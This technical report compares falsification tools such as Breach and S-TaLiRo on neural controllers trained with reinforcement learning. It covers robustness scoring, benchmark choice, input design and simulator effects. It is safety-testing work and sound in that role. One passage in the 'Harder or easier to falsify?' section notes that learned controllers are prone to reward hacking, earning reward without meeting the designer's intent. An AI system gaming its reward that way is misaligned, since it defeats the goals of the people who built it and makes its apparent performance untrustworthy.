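# Comparing falsification tools such as Breach and S-TaLiRo on controllers trained with reinforcement learning

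## What falsification tools do, and what changes when the controller is learned

Falsification is a way of testing a control system in simulation. An engineer states a requirement in a formal language, for instance that a car's speed must not pass 120 in the first 20 seconds. A program then simulates the system again and again with different inputs, looking for one that makes it violate the requirement. Such an input is a falsifying input, or counterexample. The two best-known programs of this kind are Breach and S-TaLiRo, free toolboxes for the engineering software MATLAB. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, described the pair as benchmark standards in the field. (A cyber-physical system is software that steers physical machinery, together with the machinery.)

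Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) noted in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* that most falsification methods were developed for conventional controllers. Engineers now also use neural networks as controllers, many of them trained with reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error. The practical question is which tool finds violations in such a controller most reliably and with the fewest simulations.

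A falsification tool searches for violations by simulating a sample of a system's possible executions. Anyone can replay the simulation to see a violation it finds, but the tool cannot prove that a system is safe, because a violation may still exist in an execution it didn't sample. For this reason, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, rank falsification among the methods with weaker guarantees. Formal verification can prove safety because it covers every possible execution of a mathematical model, but it often fails to scale to large systems.

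### The closed loop and the learned controller

A control system is a loop between a plant, which is the physical process as the simulator represents it, and a controller. The controller repeatedly reads the plant's state and an external input, then issues a command that changes the plant's state. In the adaptive cruise control system that Song and colleagues studied, the command is the acceleration of a car that follows another car, and the external input is the front car's acceleration. A falsification tool sets the front car's acceleration and tries to make the following car err. In some other systems, the tool also chooses the simulation's initial state.

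Two kinds of conventional controller recur in the comparisons. A PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller computes its command from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. A model predictive controller uses a model of the plant to predict what will happen over a short horizon, picks the best command and repeats the calculation at the next step.

A learned controller puts a neural network in the same place. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the network by letting it act on the simulated plant and giving it a number, the reward, after each step. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, at most 1, can make later rewards count for less. In the cruise control system, the reward penalises the follower for breaking the safety distance and rises as its speed nears the target. A network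 can also learn without a reward, by imitating recorded examples. Several benchmarks in this literature contain such networks, which are learned controllers but not RL controllers.

Five training algorithms come up repeatedly. Each trains an actor network, which becomes the controller, and a critic network, which estimates future reward. The algorithm uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor.

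- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) shifts the actor towards the commands that the critic rates highest.
- TD3 (twin-delayed DDPG) adds a second critic and uses the lower of the two estimates, since a single critic tends to overrate commands.
- A2C (advantage actor-critic) makes a command more likely if it earned more than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it earned less.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) works on the same principle but limits how far one update can move the actor.
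- SAC (soft actor-critic) adds a bonus for randomness in the actor's commands, so that it keeps exploring.

The network's weights usually stay fixed after training, so the tool tests an ordinary function from observations to commands, regardless of which training algorithm produced it.

### Turning a requirement into a number

Signal temporal logic (STL) is the usual language for the requirements. It starts from inequalities on signals, which are its atoms, and combines them with "not", "and" and operators that refer to a window of time. Besides a verdict of true or false, STL gives every simulated behaviour a robustness value: positive if the behaviour satisfies the requirement, negative if it violates it, and larger in size the wider the margin. Write ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of requirement φ at time t. The standard definition, which Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) set out in *Large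 Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, builds the value up piece by piece:

- Atom: the robustness of "h(x(t)) ≥ 0" is h(x(t)) itself, where x(t) is the value of the signals at time t.
- Negation: ρ(not φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t).
- Conjunction: ρ(φ and ψ, t) is the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t).
- Always: ρ(always φ within [a, b], t) is the smallest value of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b.
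- Eventually: the same, with the largest value in place of the smallest.

"Or" follows from negation and conjunction, and takes the larger of two values. (STL also has an "until" operator, from which "always" and "eventually" derive.)

An aviation requirement in Corso and colleagues' survey shows how the rules combine. Two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. The score at each moment is the larger of two numbers, the horizontal separation minus 500 and the vertical separation minus 100. Aircraft 300 feet apart horizontally and 250 vertically score the larger of −200 and 150, which is 150, so they are safe. If the vertical separation shrinks to 80 feet, the score is −20. "Always" then takes the lowest score over the whole flight, so a violation at any moment makes the flight's score negative.

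Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues work through a simpler case, a simulated car with an automatic transmission. Its conventional gearbox controller has no neural network, but robustness would be calculated the same way if it did. The car starts at rest, and the inputs over 50 seconds are throttle, from 0 to 100, and brake, from 0 to 325. The requirement is that speed stays at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Its atom is 120 − speed ≥ 0, so the robustness of a simulation is 120 minus the highest speed in those 20 seconds.

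A tool searches over a few control points and interpolates between them, because it cannot search every possible throttle signal. Here the control points are evenly spaced, seven for the throttle and three for the brake, so each candidate input is a list of ten numbers. One candidate sets full throttle at the first three control points, none afterwards, and no brake. The car peaks at about 119.6 within the window, and the robustness is +0.42. The car passes 120 shortly after the window ends, when the requirement no longer applies. A second candidate holds full throttle throughout. The car reaches about 120.2 at 20 seconds, so the robustness is −0.21 and the input is a counterexample. The third throttle point falls at about 17 seconds, so within the window the two signals differ only in roughly the last three seconds.

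### The search loop

With robustness as the score, falsification becomes an optimisation problem of minimising ρ over the allowed inputs. The search only needs to find a value below zero, which need not be the true minimum.

1. Propose an input, as a list of control points within the allowed ranges. The first proposals are typically random.
2. Build the full input signal by interpolation, and simulate plant and controller together on it.
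3. Compute the robustness of the resulting behaviour.
4. If the robustness is negative, stop and report the input as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise give the result to the optimiser, which uses the values so far to propose another input. Repeat until the budget, a limit on simulations or time, runs out.

A run is one complete search of this kind. In the transmission example, a run would continue after the first candidate, because +0.42 is close to zero but still positive, and would end at the second.

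The loop treats the system as a black box, so the tool has access only to the system's input and output signals. With a neural controller this is usually a choice, since the tool could in principle read the weights from a file. White-box methods analyse the weights, but Corso and colleagues judge networks with millions of parameters generally too large for that. Grey-box methods use partial knowledge of the internals. A black-box tool runs unchanged on a PID controller, a model predictive controller or a neural network, so an experimenter can swap controllers without changing the rest of the test. The disadvantage is that the optimiser has to infer from a limited number of simulations what might have been read directly from the weights.

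### Breach, S-TaLiRo and their descendants

Alexandre Donzé published Breach in 2010. In 2011, Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues presented S-TaLiRo, a tool from Arizona State University and the University of Colorado, in the paper *S-TaLiRo*. It already used the loop above, in which a sampler proposes an input, the simulator runs it, and an analyser returns a robustness value to the sampler. In the demonstration, S-TaLiRo searched a heating model with ten rooms, using an input signal with four control points, and found a violation with robustness −0.429. At the time, Breach could compute robustness but could not falsify arbitrary models in Simulink, MATLAB's block-diagram simulator.

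By 2020, when Corso and colleagues surveyed the field, Breach and S-TaLiRo were both open-source toolboxes that took Simulink models or MATLAB functions and minimised robustness for requirements in temporal logic. Both offered simulated annealing and genetic algorithms. S-TaLiRo also had the cross-entropy method, a search with adaptive restarts, and plain random sampling, while Breach had the evolutionary optimiser CMA-ES and a globalised form of the Nelder–Mead method. A result in which Breach beats S-TaLiRo is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which optimiser each tool used.

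A smaller difference is in how the tools score robustness. The original S-TaLiRo used metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, and measured robustness as a signed distance to the boundary of the permitted region. For a limit on a single signal, such as speed, this agrees with the STL definition. For an atom such as 2x − y ≥ 0, it gives the STL value divided by √5. The sign, and therefore the verdict, is the same under both definitions.

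*BreachFlows* (Donzé, 2020) reports that Breach has been used in industry, particularly the car industry, and describes an extension that the company Decyphir was developing for industrial users. Breach's page at Verimag, a research laboratory in Grenoble, lists support for simulators other than Simulink. S-TaLiRo has a Python successor, Ψ-TaLiRo. *PSY-TaLiRo* (Thibeault, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) presents it as fully modular, so users can replace the optimiser or the robustness calculation with their own.

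Neither Breach nor the original S-TaLiRo entered the 2026 edition of ARCH-COMP, the yearly friendly competition of tools for hybrid systems (systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching), but other entrants used their code. According to the *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), ForeSee builds on Breach and adds a tree search over the parts of the requirement, while FlexiFal uses Breach only to compute robustness. ARIsTEO builds on S-TaLiRo and searches a fast approximation of the slow simulator. ATheNA combines S-TaLiRo's robustness score with scores that engineers write by hand. Ψ-TaLiRo competed under its own name. A good result for ForeSee is therefore some evidence about Breach's code, but it isn't a result for Breach itself. A good result for FlexiFal is hardly any evidence about Breach's search.

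### Reinforcement learning on the other side of the test

Some papers with very similar titles use reinforcement learning as the search method. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to produce the external input to a conventional automatic transmission. Breach and S-TaLiRo normally fix the whole input signal before a simulation starts, whereas the agent picks each input value during the simulation, after seeing how the system has responded so far. Its reward at each step is exp(−ρ) − 1, which grows as the robustness ρ falls. CRLFal, which first entered ARCH-COMP in 2026, also generates inputs with reinforcement learning, using DDPG. A mention of "DDPG" in a paper may therefore refer to either the controller under test or the testing tool. This report is concerned with comparisons in which the network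 is under test, whatever the search method.

### Harder or easier to falsify?

There are reasons to expect a learned controller to fail more readily than a PID or model predictive one. Manganaris and colleagues note that learned robot controllers generalise poorly to situations unlike their training and that carefully chosen inputs can make them act wrongly. They also note that these controllers are prone to reward hacking, in which training produces a controller that earns reward without doing what the designer wanted. Even without reward hacking, maximising the reward is not the same as meeting the requirement. A cruise controller that is rewarded for speed and penalised for following too closely may earn the most reward by occasionally breaching the safety distance for a short time, which the STL requirement never allows.

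But a neural network controller could also make guided search less effective. An optimiser makes progress when similar inputs give similar robustness, because a slightly better input then indicates where to search next. A network's output can change abruptly when its observations change slightly, and if this makes robustness jump too, robustness becomes a less useful guide for the search. Violations might then be common but scattered, or rare and confined to small regions that the robustness values don't lead towards. Conventional systems can also have jumps, caused by gearboxes and other switching logic. These arguments don't resolve the question, which Song and colleagues investigated by experiment.

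If a tool rarely finds a violation, the controller may be good or the search may be poor, and one tool's result on one controller is not enough to tell which. Running several tools on the same controller and requirement, with the same allowed inputs, helps because a genuine counterexample from one tool shows that the others missed a violation. A badly trained network may violate its requirement on almost any input, in which case every tool succeeds within a few simulations and the comparison does not distinguish between them.

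## Choosing the controllers and the simulators

No theory predicts which search method will do best on a given system. Researchers can only compare these methods by experiment, as Nejati, Gaaloul and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations in Simulink Models*. The results therefore depend heavily on which systems they test. Three public collections supply ready-made RL controllers, while other collections contain neural networks trained without RL.

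### Test systems with RL controllers

Song and colleagues gathered nine Simulink models from MathWorks toolboxes and the research literature, choosing only open-source models with enough documentation for the team to design a reward. Each model came with a conventional controller, and the team trained neural controllers to replace it.

| System | Task | Conventional controller | Simulink blocks | RL controllers |
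|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Keep a safe distance from the car ahead | Model predictive | 297 | DDPG, TD3, SAC |
| Lane keeping | Stay in the centre of the lane | Model predictive | 427 | DDPG, PPO, A2C, SAC |
| Parking | Park on a target spot | Model predictive | 224 | DDPG, TD3 |
| Chemical reactor | Move to a new conversion rate | Model predictive | 316 | DDPG, PPO, TD3 |
| Rocket landing | Land on a target position | Model predictive | 175 | DDPG |
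| Fuel control | Hold the air-to-fuel ratio | PI and feedforward | 281 | DDPG, PPO, A2C |
| Wind turbine | Keep components at demanded values | PID and lookup table | 161 | DDPG, PPO |
| Steam condenser | Hold the pressure | PID | 56 | DDPG, PPO, A2C |
| Water tank | Hold the water level | PID | 919 | DDPG, TD3 |

That makes 23 RL controllers on nine plants. The water tank model has the most blocks even though it is relatively easy to control, so block count, a common measure of a Simulink model's complexity, is a poor guide to how hard the control task is. The rewards differ from plant to plant and partly overlap with the requirements. In fuel control, for instance, the reward rises as the air-to-fuel ratio nears its reference and turns negative when the deviation passes a threshold. Training has therefore already pushed the network away from the kind of violation that the tools look for.

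The second collection is in Python. For *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu and colleagues (2019) trained networks for 15 systems with DDPG, taking about 15 to 20 minutes for each. They wanted to build shields, simple programs that take over when a network is about to leave a region known to be safe. To see how often the networks failed without a shield, they simulated each one 1,000 times, for 5,000 steps of 0.01 seconds. Eight networks failed at least once, and the seven that never failed included the controllers for a satellite, a DC motor and data-centre cooling.

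Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems through the Lens of Synthesized Proxy Programs*, used the same eight systems to compare Ψ-TaLiRo with their own tool, which searches on an imitation of the controller that takes less computation to run. They took the trained networks from Zhu and colleagues' released code, but the layer sizes they list for six of the eight systems differ from those in the original paper.

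| System | Failures in 1,000 simulations (Zhu) | Hidden layers (Zhu) | Hidden layers (Shi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | 371 | 240, 200 | 280, 240, 200 |
| Quadcopter | 182 | 300, 200 | 240, 200 |
| Self-driving | 61 | 300, 200 | 300, 250, 200 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 240, 200 | 280, 240, 200 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 300, 200 | 300, 250, 200 |
| 8-car platoon | 40 | 500, 400, 300 | 400, 300, 200 |
| Lane keeping | 36 | 240, 200 | 240, 200 |
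| 4-car platoon | 8 | 500, 400, 300 | 500, 400, 300 |

The requirements changed too. In the original cart-pole system, a cart balances a pole that may lean at most 30 degrees. Shi and colleagues allow 90 degrees but add limits on two velocities, and their simulations last 200 or 300 steps. The failure counts in the table are therefore a poor guide to how hard the later versions are to falsify, even though the systems have the same names.

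The third collection uses a physics engine, a program that computes how solid bodies move and collide. In *Towards Building AI-CPS with NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2023), Zhou, Song and colleagues set up eight manipulation tasks in NVIDIA's robot simulator. A Franka Emika Panda arm with seven joints has to reach a point, stack cubes, put a peg in a hole, balance a ball on a tray, catch a ball, push a ball into a hole, open a door or lay a cloth on a table. The falsification tool chooses only the starting position of an object or target, so the search space is much smaller than for a signal that varies over time.

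Of the five training algorithms tried on these tasks, only PPO and its predecessor TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) produced working controllers, while DDPG, TD3 and SAC failed. One possible reason is that these three learn from stored past experience, which may work poorly with Isaac Sim's many parallel simulations. If so, the choice of simulator affected which RL controllers were available to test.

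### Neural networks that learned without a reward

Most models in the ARCH-COMP falsification category have conventional controllers. Two have neural controllers, but neither is documented as having been trained with reinforcement learning.

One of the controllers holds a levitating magnet at a reference position. Khandait and colleagues trace it to a MathWorks example of NARMA-L2 control. In this method, an engineer trains a network on recorded inputs and outputs to predict the plant's next output in the form f + g·u, where u is the command and f and g depend on past behaviour. Solving for u gives the controller, u = (desired output − f)/g. The training uses no reward, so this is not an RL controller.

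The other regulates a steam condenser with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs. The 2026 competition report cites a 2019 paper by Yaghoubi and Fainekos for it but does not state how the network was trained, so it should count as a learned controller whose training is undocumented. Song and colleagues took their condenser from the same 2019 paper but used DDPG, PPO and A2C controllers, so results for "the steam condenser" can refer to quite different networks.

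The competition also includes five synthetic models, SB1 to SB5, generated by a program called FalBenchGen. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) describes each as an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, trained on synthetic data for one safety property. The network represents the entire system and maps one or two input signals to one or two output signals over 24 seconds, with no plant, controller or feedback loop. Such models are useful for testing optimisers on functions that a neural network computes, but they can't show how a tool performs on a controller trained with reinforcement learning.

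It is also unclear whether some other Simulink systems use controllers trained with RL. The project page *Benchmarks* describes eight systems, which pair each of four plants (cruise control, fuel control, steam condenser and water tank) with two neural controllers. It mentions both imitation and reinforcement learning but does not specify which one its networks used. The difference could matter for falsification, because an imitation-trained controller fails mainly where its recorded training data was sparse, whereas an RL controller is prone to reward hacking.

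### What the simulator changes

The choice of simulator limits which tools can be compared. Breach and S-TaLiRo work with Simulink models and MATLAB functions, so Song and colleagues could run both. Shi and colleagues, whose test systems were in Python, left out Breach and several other tools because they expected compatibility problems and worried that differences between programming languages would distort the results. Zhou and colleagues wrote a new framework to connect STL falsification to Isaac Sim, using random search and two optimisers from the Python library SciPy. As a result, no tool appears in more than one of the three studies, and their results can't be combined into a ranking.

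This is a practical barrier more than a fundamental one. MATLAB can call Python code, so an experimenter could wrap a Python system as a MATLAB function and give it to Breach, though this would add some overhead to every simulation. The barrier may also shrink because the ARCH-COMP organisers plan to revise their rules to admit Python models.

**Time step and solver.** A simulator advances a continuous process in small steps, and their size can create or remove a violation. Suppose a plant's position x changes at a rate equal to the controller's command, u = −12x. Starting from x = 1, the exact solution shrinks towards zero and never becomes negative. The simplest solver, forward Euler, multiplies x by 1 − 12h at each step of length h. The factor is 0.88 when h = 0.01, so x stays positive, but it is −0.2 when h = 0.1, so the first step takes x to −0.2 and violates the requirement "x is never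 negative".

That violation is genuine if the real controller updates its command only ten times a second and holds it between updates, because the real system then behaves the same way. If the controller reacts continuously, the counterexample is a numerical error. A study should therefore report both the controller's update interval and the solver's step. This matters more for neural controllers, because their abrupt reactions have the same effect as replacing the 12 in this example with a much larger number.

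**Determinism.** The search loop requires each input to have one robustness value. A Simulink model with fixed settings and no random blocks normally meets this requirement on one machine. Controllers trained with PPO or SAC commonly break it because they draw their commands at random unless the experimenter switches this off for testing. Another common cause is running on a GPU, a processor that does many calculations at once. It may add up numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences can grow when bodies collide. An optimiser may then pursue a low value that occurred by chance and that it can't reproduce. Different software versions cause a milder form of the problem. The ARCH-COMP entrants used various machines and releases of MATLAB, and differences in configuration caused some discrepancies between reported and validated results.

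Judging from Song and colleagues' timings, one simulation took about 0.3 seconds for the steam condenser and about 52 seconds for the rocket on the same type of server. At that speed, a run of 300 rocket simulations takes more than four hours, and 30 such runs with each of four optimisers could take over 500 hours. Slow systems therefore push researchers towards small simulation budgets.

The neural network's share of the running time depends on the system. When Shi and colleagues ran Ψ-TaLiRo on the self-driving system, the controller used 78.8% of the time, the plant 14.2% and the search algorithm 7.0%. In Song and colleagues' lane-keeping timings, by contrast, a simulation took about one second with the RL controllers, compared with about 8.5 seconds with the model predictive controller, which solves an optimisation problem at every step. A tool that saves time by avoiding calls to the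 network will look much better on the self-driving system than on lane keeping.

**Parallel execution.** A GPU simulator such as Isaac Sim can run many copies of a task at once. Random search can take full advantage of this because its inputs don't depend on one another, and CMA-ES can simulate a whole generation of inputs together. Nelder–Mead and simulated annealing mostly need the last result to choose the next input. Methods that work in batches therefore compare better on elapsed time than on number of simulations.

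Physics engines compute contact only approximately. They may let two bodies overlap slightly and then push them apart too hard, for example when a peg touches the rim of a hole. A falsification tool searches for the worst behaviour the simulator can produce, so it will also find the simulator's errors if those lower the robustness. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes an NVIDIA framework for robot learning, cites three earlier studies in which controllers trained on its assembly tasks transferred to real robots. This is some evidence that good engines simulate ordinary contacts accurately enough for useful work, but a counterexample may depend on an unusual contact that nobody has compared with reality. CSIRO's *Manipulation Benchmark* offers recordings of real manipulation tasks for such comparisons. Where no recordings exist, an experimenter can at least replay a counterexample with a smaller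 time step or in a second engine.

### Which systems stay in the test

Researchers rarely test every controller they train. Song and colleagues tried different learning algorithms, settings and rewards, and kept the best variants. This is reasonable, since an engineer would do the same before deployment, but it removes controllers with frequent, obvious failures and leaves those whose failures are rare or absent. The results therefore apply to the best of many attempts, and are weak evidence of how often a typical training run produces an unsafe controller.

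They also planned to run falsification only on systems that had not violated their hard safety requirement in 100 random simulations, but the published results include several controllers that failed in the first simulation of every run. They probably applied the filter to plants rather than to individual controllers, since every plant had at least one controller that never failed the random test.

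Even a filter this strict leaves controllers that vary widely in how hard they are to falsify. A controller that fails on 3% of random inputs has about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent random simulations, but random search would almost certainly find a violation within 300. If the failure rate is 0.1%, random search would find a violation in only about 26% of 300-simulation runs, so a good optimiser could show an advantage.

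Shi and colleagues made the opposite choice and dropped the seven systems that had "perfect performance" in the original experiments. If every remaining system can fail, a run that finds no failure is more likely to reflect a weakness in the tool. But 1,000 simulations without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and Zhu and colleagues' safety proofs covered the shield programs, not the networks. The discarded systems may therefore have rare failures, which are where guided search is most useful. The choice also depended on the original requirements and simulation lengths, and some of the seven might well have failed under new ones.

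Controllers that fail immediately add the same perfect score to every tool's average, which makes the tools look more alike. Some of the robot tasks come close to this. With random starting positions, the PPO controller completed the peg-in-hole task in 85 of 100 attempts. At a failure rate of 15%, random search needs only about seven simulations on average to find a failure, so an optimiser has little room to do better.

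### How many checkpoints to test

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's weights. Two training runs with the same algorithm, plant and reward can produce quite different checkpoints if their random seeds differ, because the seed affects both the initial weights and the situations the network is trained on. Robot-learning researchers routinely account for this. For example, the published training curves for robosuite, a set of simulated robot tasks, show the mean and spread over five seeds. Song and colleagues' comparison uses one checkpoint per algorithm for each plant. Thirty search runs on that checkpoint measure how reliably a tool falsifies one particular network, but they don't show whether, for example, PPO produces more easily falsified controllers than DDPG.

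A study comparing two training algorithms needs at least four checkpoints from each to reach the usual 5% significance threshold with Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. If a tool falsifies every checkpoint from one algorithm and none from the other, the p-value is 0.10 with three checkpoints per algorithm, 0.03 with four, and 0.008 with five. With five per algorithm, however, a less extreme result such as five falsified against two is not significant. Ten per algorithm are enough to detect a difference such as nine against three.

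Five independently trained checkpoints per algorithm and plant are a sensible minimum, and ten are better if the study makes claims about training algorithms. A study that only compares tools can use fewer per algorithm if it covers more plants, because every tool is tested on the same networks. Checkpoints from the same training run are not independent and shouldn't count towards these numbers. They are still useful for varying how hard falsification is, since an early checkpoint usually fails more often than a late one.

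### A practical test of a benchmark

A controller and requirement help to rank tools only if some tools succeed on them and others don't, or if the tools differ clearly in the number of simulations they need. By this standard, much of the nine-system collection contributes little. In tests with 300 simulations per run and two optimisers from each tool, 12 of the 23 RL controllers met their requirements in every run, and another three violated theirs in the first simulation of every run. Three lane-keeping controllers failed in at least 28 of 30 runs with every optimiser, so they can separate the tools only by speed. That leaves three controllers for cruise control and two for fuel control, and on one of these five, no optimiser succeeded more than once in 30 runs.

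A small change to the requirement is often enough to make a system useful for comparing tools. In the 2026 ARCH-COMP results for inputs of a fixed form, every tool that attempted the magnet system, whose controller was not trained with RL, falsified the standard requirement in all ten runs. The organisers also set a version that tolerates slightly larger position errors by raising the coefficient β from 0.03 to 0.04. On that version, the number of successful runs ranged from zero to ten, depending on the tool.

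An experimenter can look for such cases in a pilot study by running random search and one or two optimisers on each candidate. If all the methods succeed or all fail, the experimenter can adjust the requirement or choose another checkpoint. The final comparison then needs fresh random seeds, so that a lucky pilot run doesn't count towards a tool's score. Candidates that no tool could falsify are worth keeping on a separate list, because a later tool may find a violation.

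## Defining the inputs and the requirement, and why the search landscape is hard

A falsification tool can find a violation only if its search space contains one. Before running the tool, the experimenter has to decide which inputs it may try and exactly what counts as a violation. On the standard benchmarks, the choice of inputs sometimes affects the result more than the choice of optimiser.

### From a signal to a list of numbers

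To turn a signal into control points, the experimenter must choose how many there are, when they fall, what range of values each may take and how to interpolate between them. Even the seven throttle points and three brake points in the transmission example from Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues make a large search space. Trying only a low, a middle and a high value at every point would take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 simulations, about 39 times the 1,500 that ARCH-COMP allows per run.

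Piecewise-constant interpolation holds each value until the next control point and then jumps. Linear interpolation joins the points with straight lines. Pchip interpolation joins them with smooth cubic curves that stay between the neighbouring values, so the signal can't leave its allowed range.

The interpolation rule can determine whether a counterexample exists at all. One ARCH-COMP requirement for a conventional fuel controller applies only after the throttle moves from below 8.8 degrees to above 40, or the reverse, within 0.05 seconds. The air-to-fuel ratio must then be close to its target from one to five seconds later. A piecewise-constant signal can make this jump. With linear interpolation between points five seconds apart, the throttle moves by at most about 0.6 degrees in 0.05 seconds, so the trigger never occurs and every input satisfies the requirement.

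*On Input Generators for Cyber-Physical Systems Falsification* (Ramezani, Donzé and colleagues, 2024) measured how much these choices matter. The study used Breach with an additive variant of robustness on 44 requirements, with five runs of up to 1,000 simulations for each. No controller in these benchmarks is documented as trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives the number of requirements that each method falsified at least once. The first method alternates between extreme and random values, the second searches along random lines, and TuRBO and πBO are forms of Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the robustness values.

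| Interpolation | Parameters per signal | Extremes and random | Line search | TuRBO | πBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise constant | 3 | 40 | 43 | 42 | 43 |
| Linear | 3 | 32 | 37 | 36 | 36 |
| Pchip | 3 | 32 | 35 | 35 | 36 |
| Piecewise constant | 5 | 39 | 43 | 42 | 43 |
| Linear | 5 | 36 | 43 | 42 | 43 |
| Pchip | 5 | 38 | 43 | 42 | 43 |

With three parameters, every method falsified seven or eight fewer requirements using pchip signals than using piecewise-constant ones. With piecewise-constant signals, the methods' counts differed by at most three. Pchip probably did worse because two of the three parameters are signal values and the third is a time, so a smooth signal can make only one gradual change, whereas a piecewise-constant signal can make a sudden step. With five parameters, the interpolation rule made almost no difference to the three guided methods.

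More parameters don't always help, because they also make the space harder to search. When Ramezani and colleagues used square waves as inputs, πBO falsified 43 requirements with three parameters and 41 with five.

The steam condenser is an extreme case, although its neural controller is not documented as trained with RL. No tool in an earlier comparison could falsify it, even though a method based on optimal control had already found a counterexample, an input that switches periodically between its two extreme values. A search over 20 independent segments has to set each value separately to produce this pattern. When the researchers instead used a square-wave generator with the period as the only free parameter, every optimiser they tried found a violation.

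The allowed input ranges need similar care. Separate ranges for throttle and brake can't exclude unlikely combinations, and ARCH-COMP lets a tool apply both fully at once. With an RL controller, the experimenter also has to compare the ranges with those used in training. If the front car in a cruise control test can brake harder than it did in training, a counterexample may show only that the network performs badly in conditions it wasn't trained on. That can be worth knowing, but a tool given the wider range will seem better at finding faults than one restricted to the training range.

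### The two ARCH-COMP input rules

ARCH-COMP runs its benchmarks under two input rules, which Khandait and colleagues call Instance 1 and Instance 2. Under Instance 1, entrants may use any piecewise-continuous signals within the allowed ranges and choose their own control points and interpolation. They must be able to justify the choice from the problem itself, without using knowledge of where the violations are. Under Instance 2, the organisers fix the format, usually a piecewise-constant signal with a set number of equal segments.

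The two rules can lead to very different searches on the same system. For the transmission, the fixed format lets each signal jump at most once every five seconds. Over 50 seconds, that gives ten values per signal and 20 dimensions in total. Under the free rule, Ψ-TaLiRo uses half as many, with ten control points in total. FalCAuN, a tool that learns a finite-state approximation of the system, also uses the free rule, setting a control point every two seconds but allowing only three throttle values and two brake values.

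The organisers have debated what the fixed format compares. In *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*, Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2021) say the main argument for it is that it makes results more comparable. They also record the objection that, with the inputs fixed, tools such as S-TaLiRo and Breach differ only in their optimisation algorithms. They reply that the comparison is still meaningful, particularly because other entrants, such as FalStar and falsify, don't work by optimising robustness in the usual way.

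The objection has force, since input generation is part of what an engineer gets from a tool, but the fixed format leaves more choice than the objection implies. A tool can still limit its search to a small family of the permitted signals. In 2021, on several problems under the fixed format, Breach searched over the timing of square pulses instead of choosing every segment separately. It falsified the steam condenser this way in 48 of 50 runs, more because of a good guess about the shape of the input than because of the optimiser.

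A comparison on RL controllers is most informative when it runs each tool once with its own default inputs and once with a common input format. If the ranking changes between the two, input generation explains at least part of the difference. A study that reports only the default inputs can show which complete package worked better, but not whether the optimiser was the reason.

### Searching over initial states and environments

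Some systems have no input signal to search over. In ARCH-COMP's F-16 model, which has a conventional controller, the tool varies only the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw, so the search has three dimensions.

A search can also vary the system itself. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, look for small deviations from the expected system that make an RL controller violate an STL requirement. They look for small deviations because a controller that fails after a slight change is more worrying than one that fails only after a drastic change. The search therefore has to find a violation while keeping the deviation small, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of a search for any violation within fixed ranges.

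*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, preprint 2024, journal version 2026) argues that a tool can't freely sample the observations of a controller that uses cameras or similar sensors. In cruise control, the front car's acceleration doesn't depend on what the following car does, so the tool may choose any signal within the range. But a camera image depends on where the car is, which depends on all the controller's earlier commands. If a tool chose the images directly, most sequences would show scenes that no real drive could produce.

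A falsification tool can search over environments instead of choosing the controller's observations directly. The tool chooses everything outside the system that could affect it, such as the positions of obstacles, and the simulator produces the observations as the simulation runs. This makes the search space much smaller. In one experiment with a simulated car, the tool chose a few obstacle positions instead of 5,000 pixel values for every control step.

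The experiment used a simulated car that had to follow a winding track without hitting obstacles. Its RL controller was trained with SAC and received an image of 100 by 50 pixels. The researchers compared random sampling, a genetic algorithm and Bayesian optimisation with several versions of their own method, which grows a tree of environments by moving obstacles in environments it has already tried. After each change, the method simulates only from the moment when the car's observations would first differ. The table gives the number of environments tested, then the number of control steps simulated, both averaged over 20 runs. The last row shows a simplified version of the tree search, which did best or nearly best on every track.

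| Method | Short track | Medium track | Long track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 84 / 3,009 | 182 / 11,564 | 240 / 21,726 |
| Genetic algorithm | 96 / 3,457 | 193 / 12,586 | 211 / 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59 / 2,199 | 123 / 7,901 | 156 / 14,411 |
| Tree of environments | 57 / 1,766 | 96 / 4,703 | 110 / 7,518 |

On the long track, random sampling needed 240 environments on average to find a failure, so roughly 0.4% of random environments led to one. Failures were rare enough for guided search to help, and the tree search needed fewer than half as many environments. It used 29% fewer environments than Bayesian optimisation and 48% fewer control steps. The saving in steps was larger because the tree search reused parts of earlier simulations, so counting only simulations would miss much of it.

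The experiment shows that searching over environments works for an RL controller with image observations. It is weaker evidence about existing tools because it included neither Breach nor S-TaLiRo, and its guided methods minimised a measure of distance to collision instead of STL robustness. The Bayesian optimiser needed a hand-made encoding of the obstacle positions, with a fixed number of obstacles. It ran with its package's default settings, and other settings might have narrowed the gap.

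### Plateaus, kinks and separate basins

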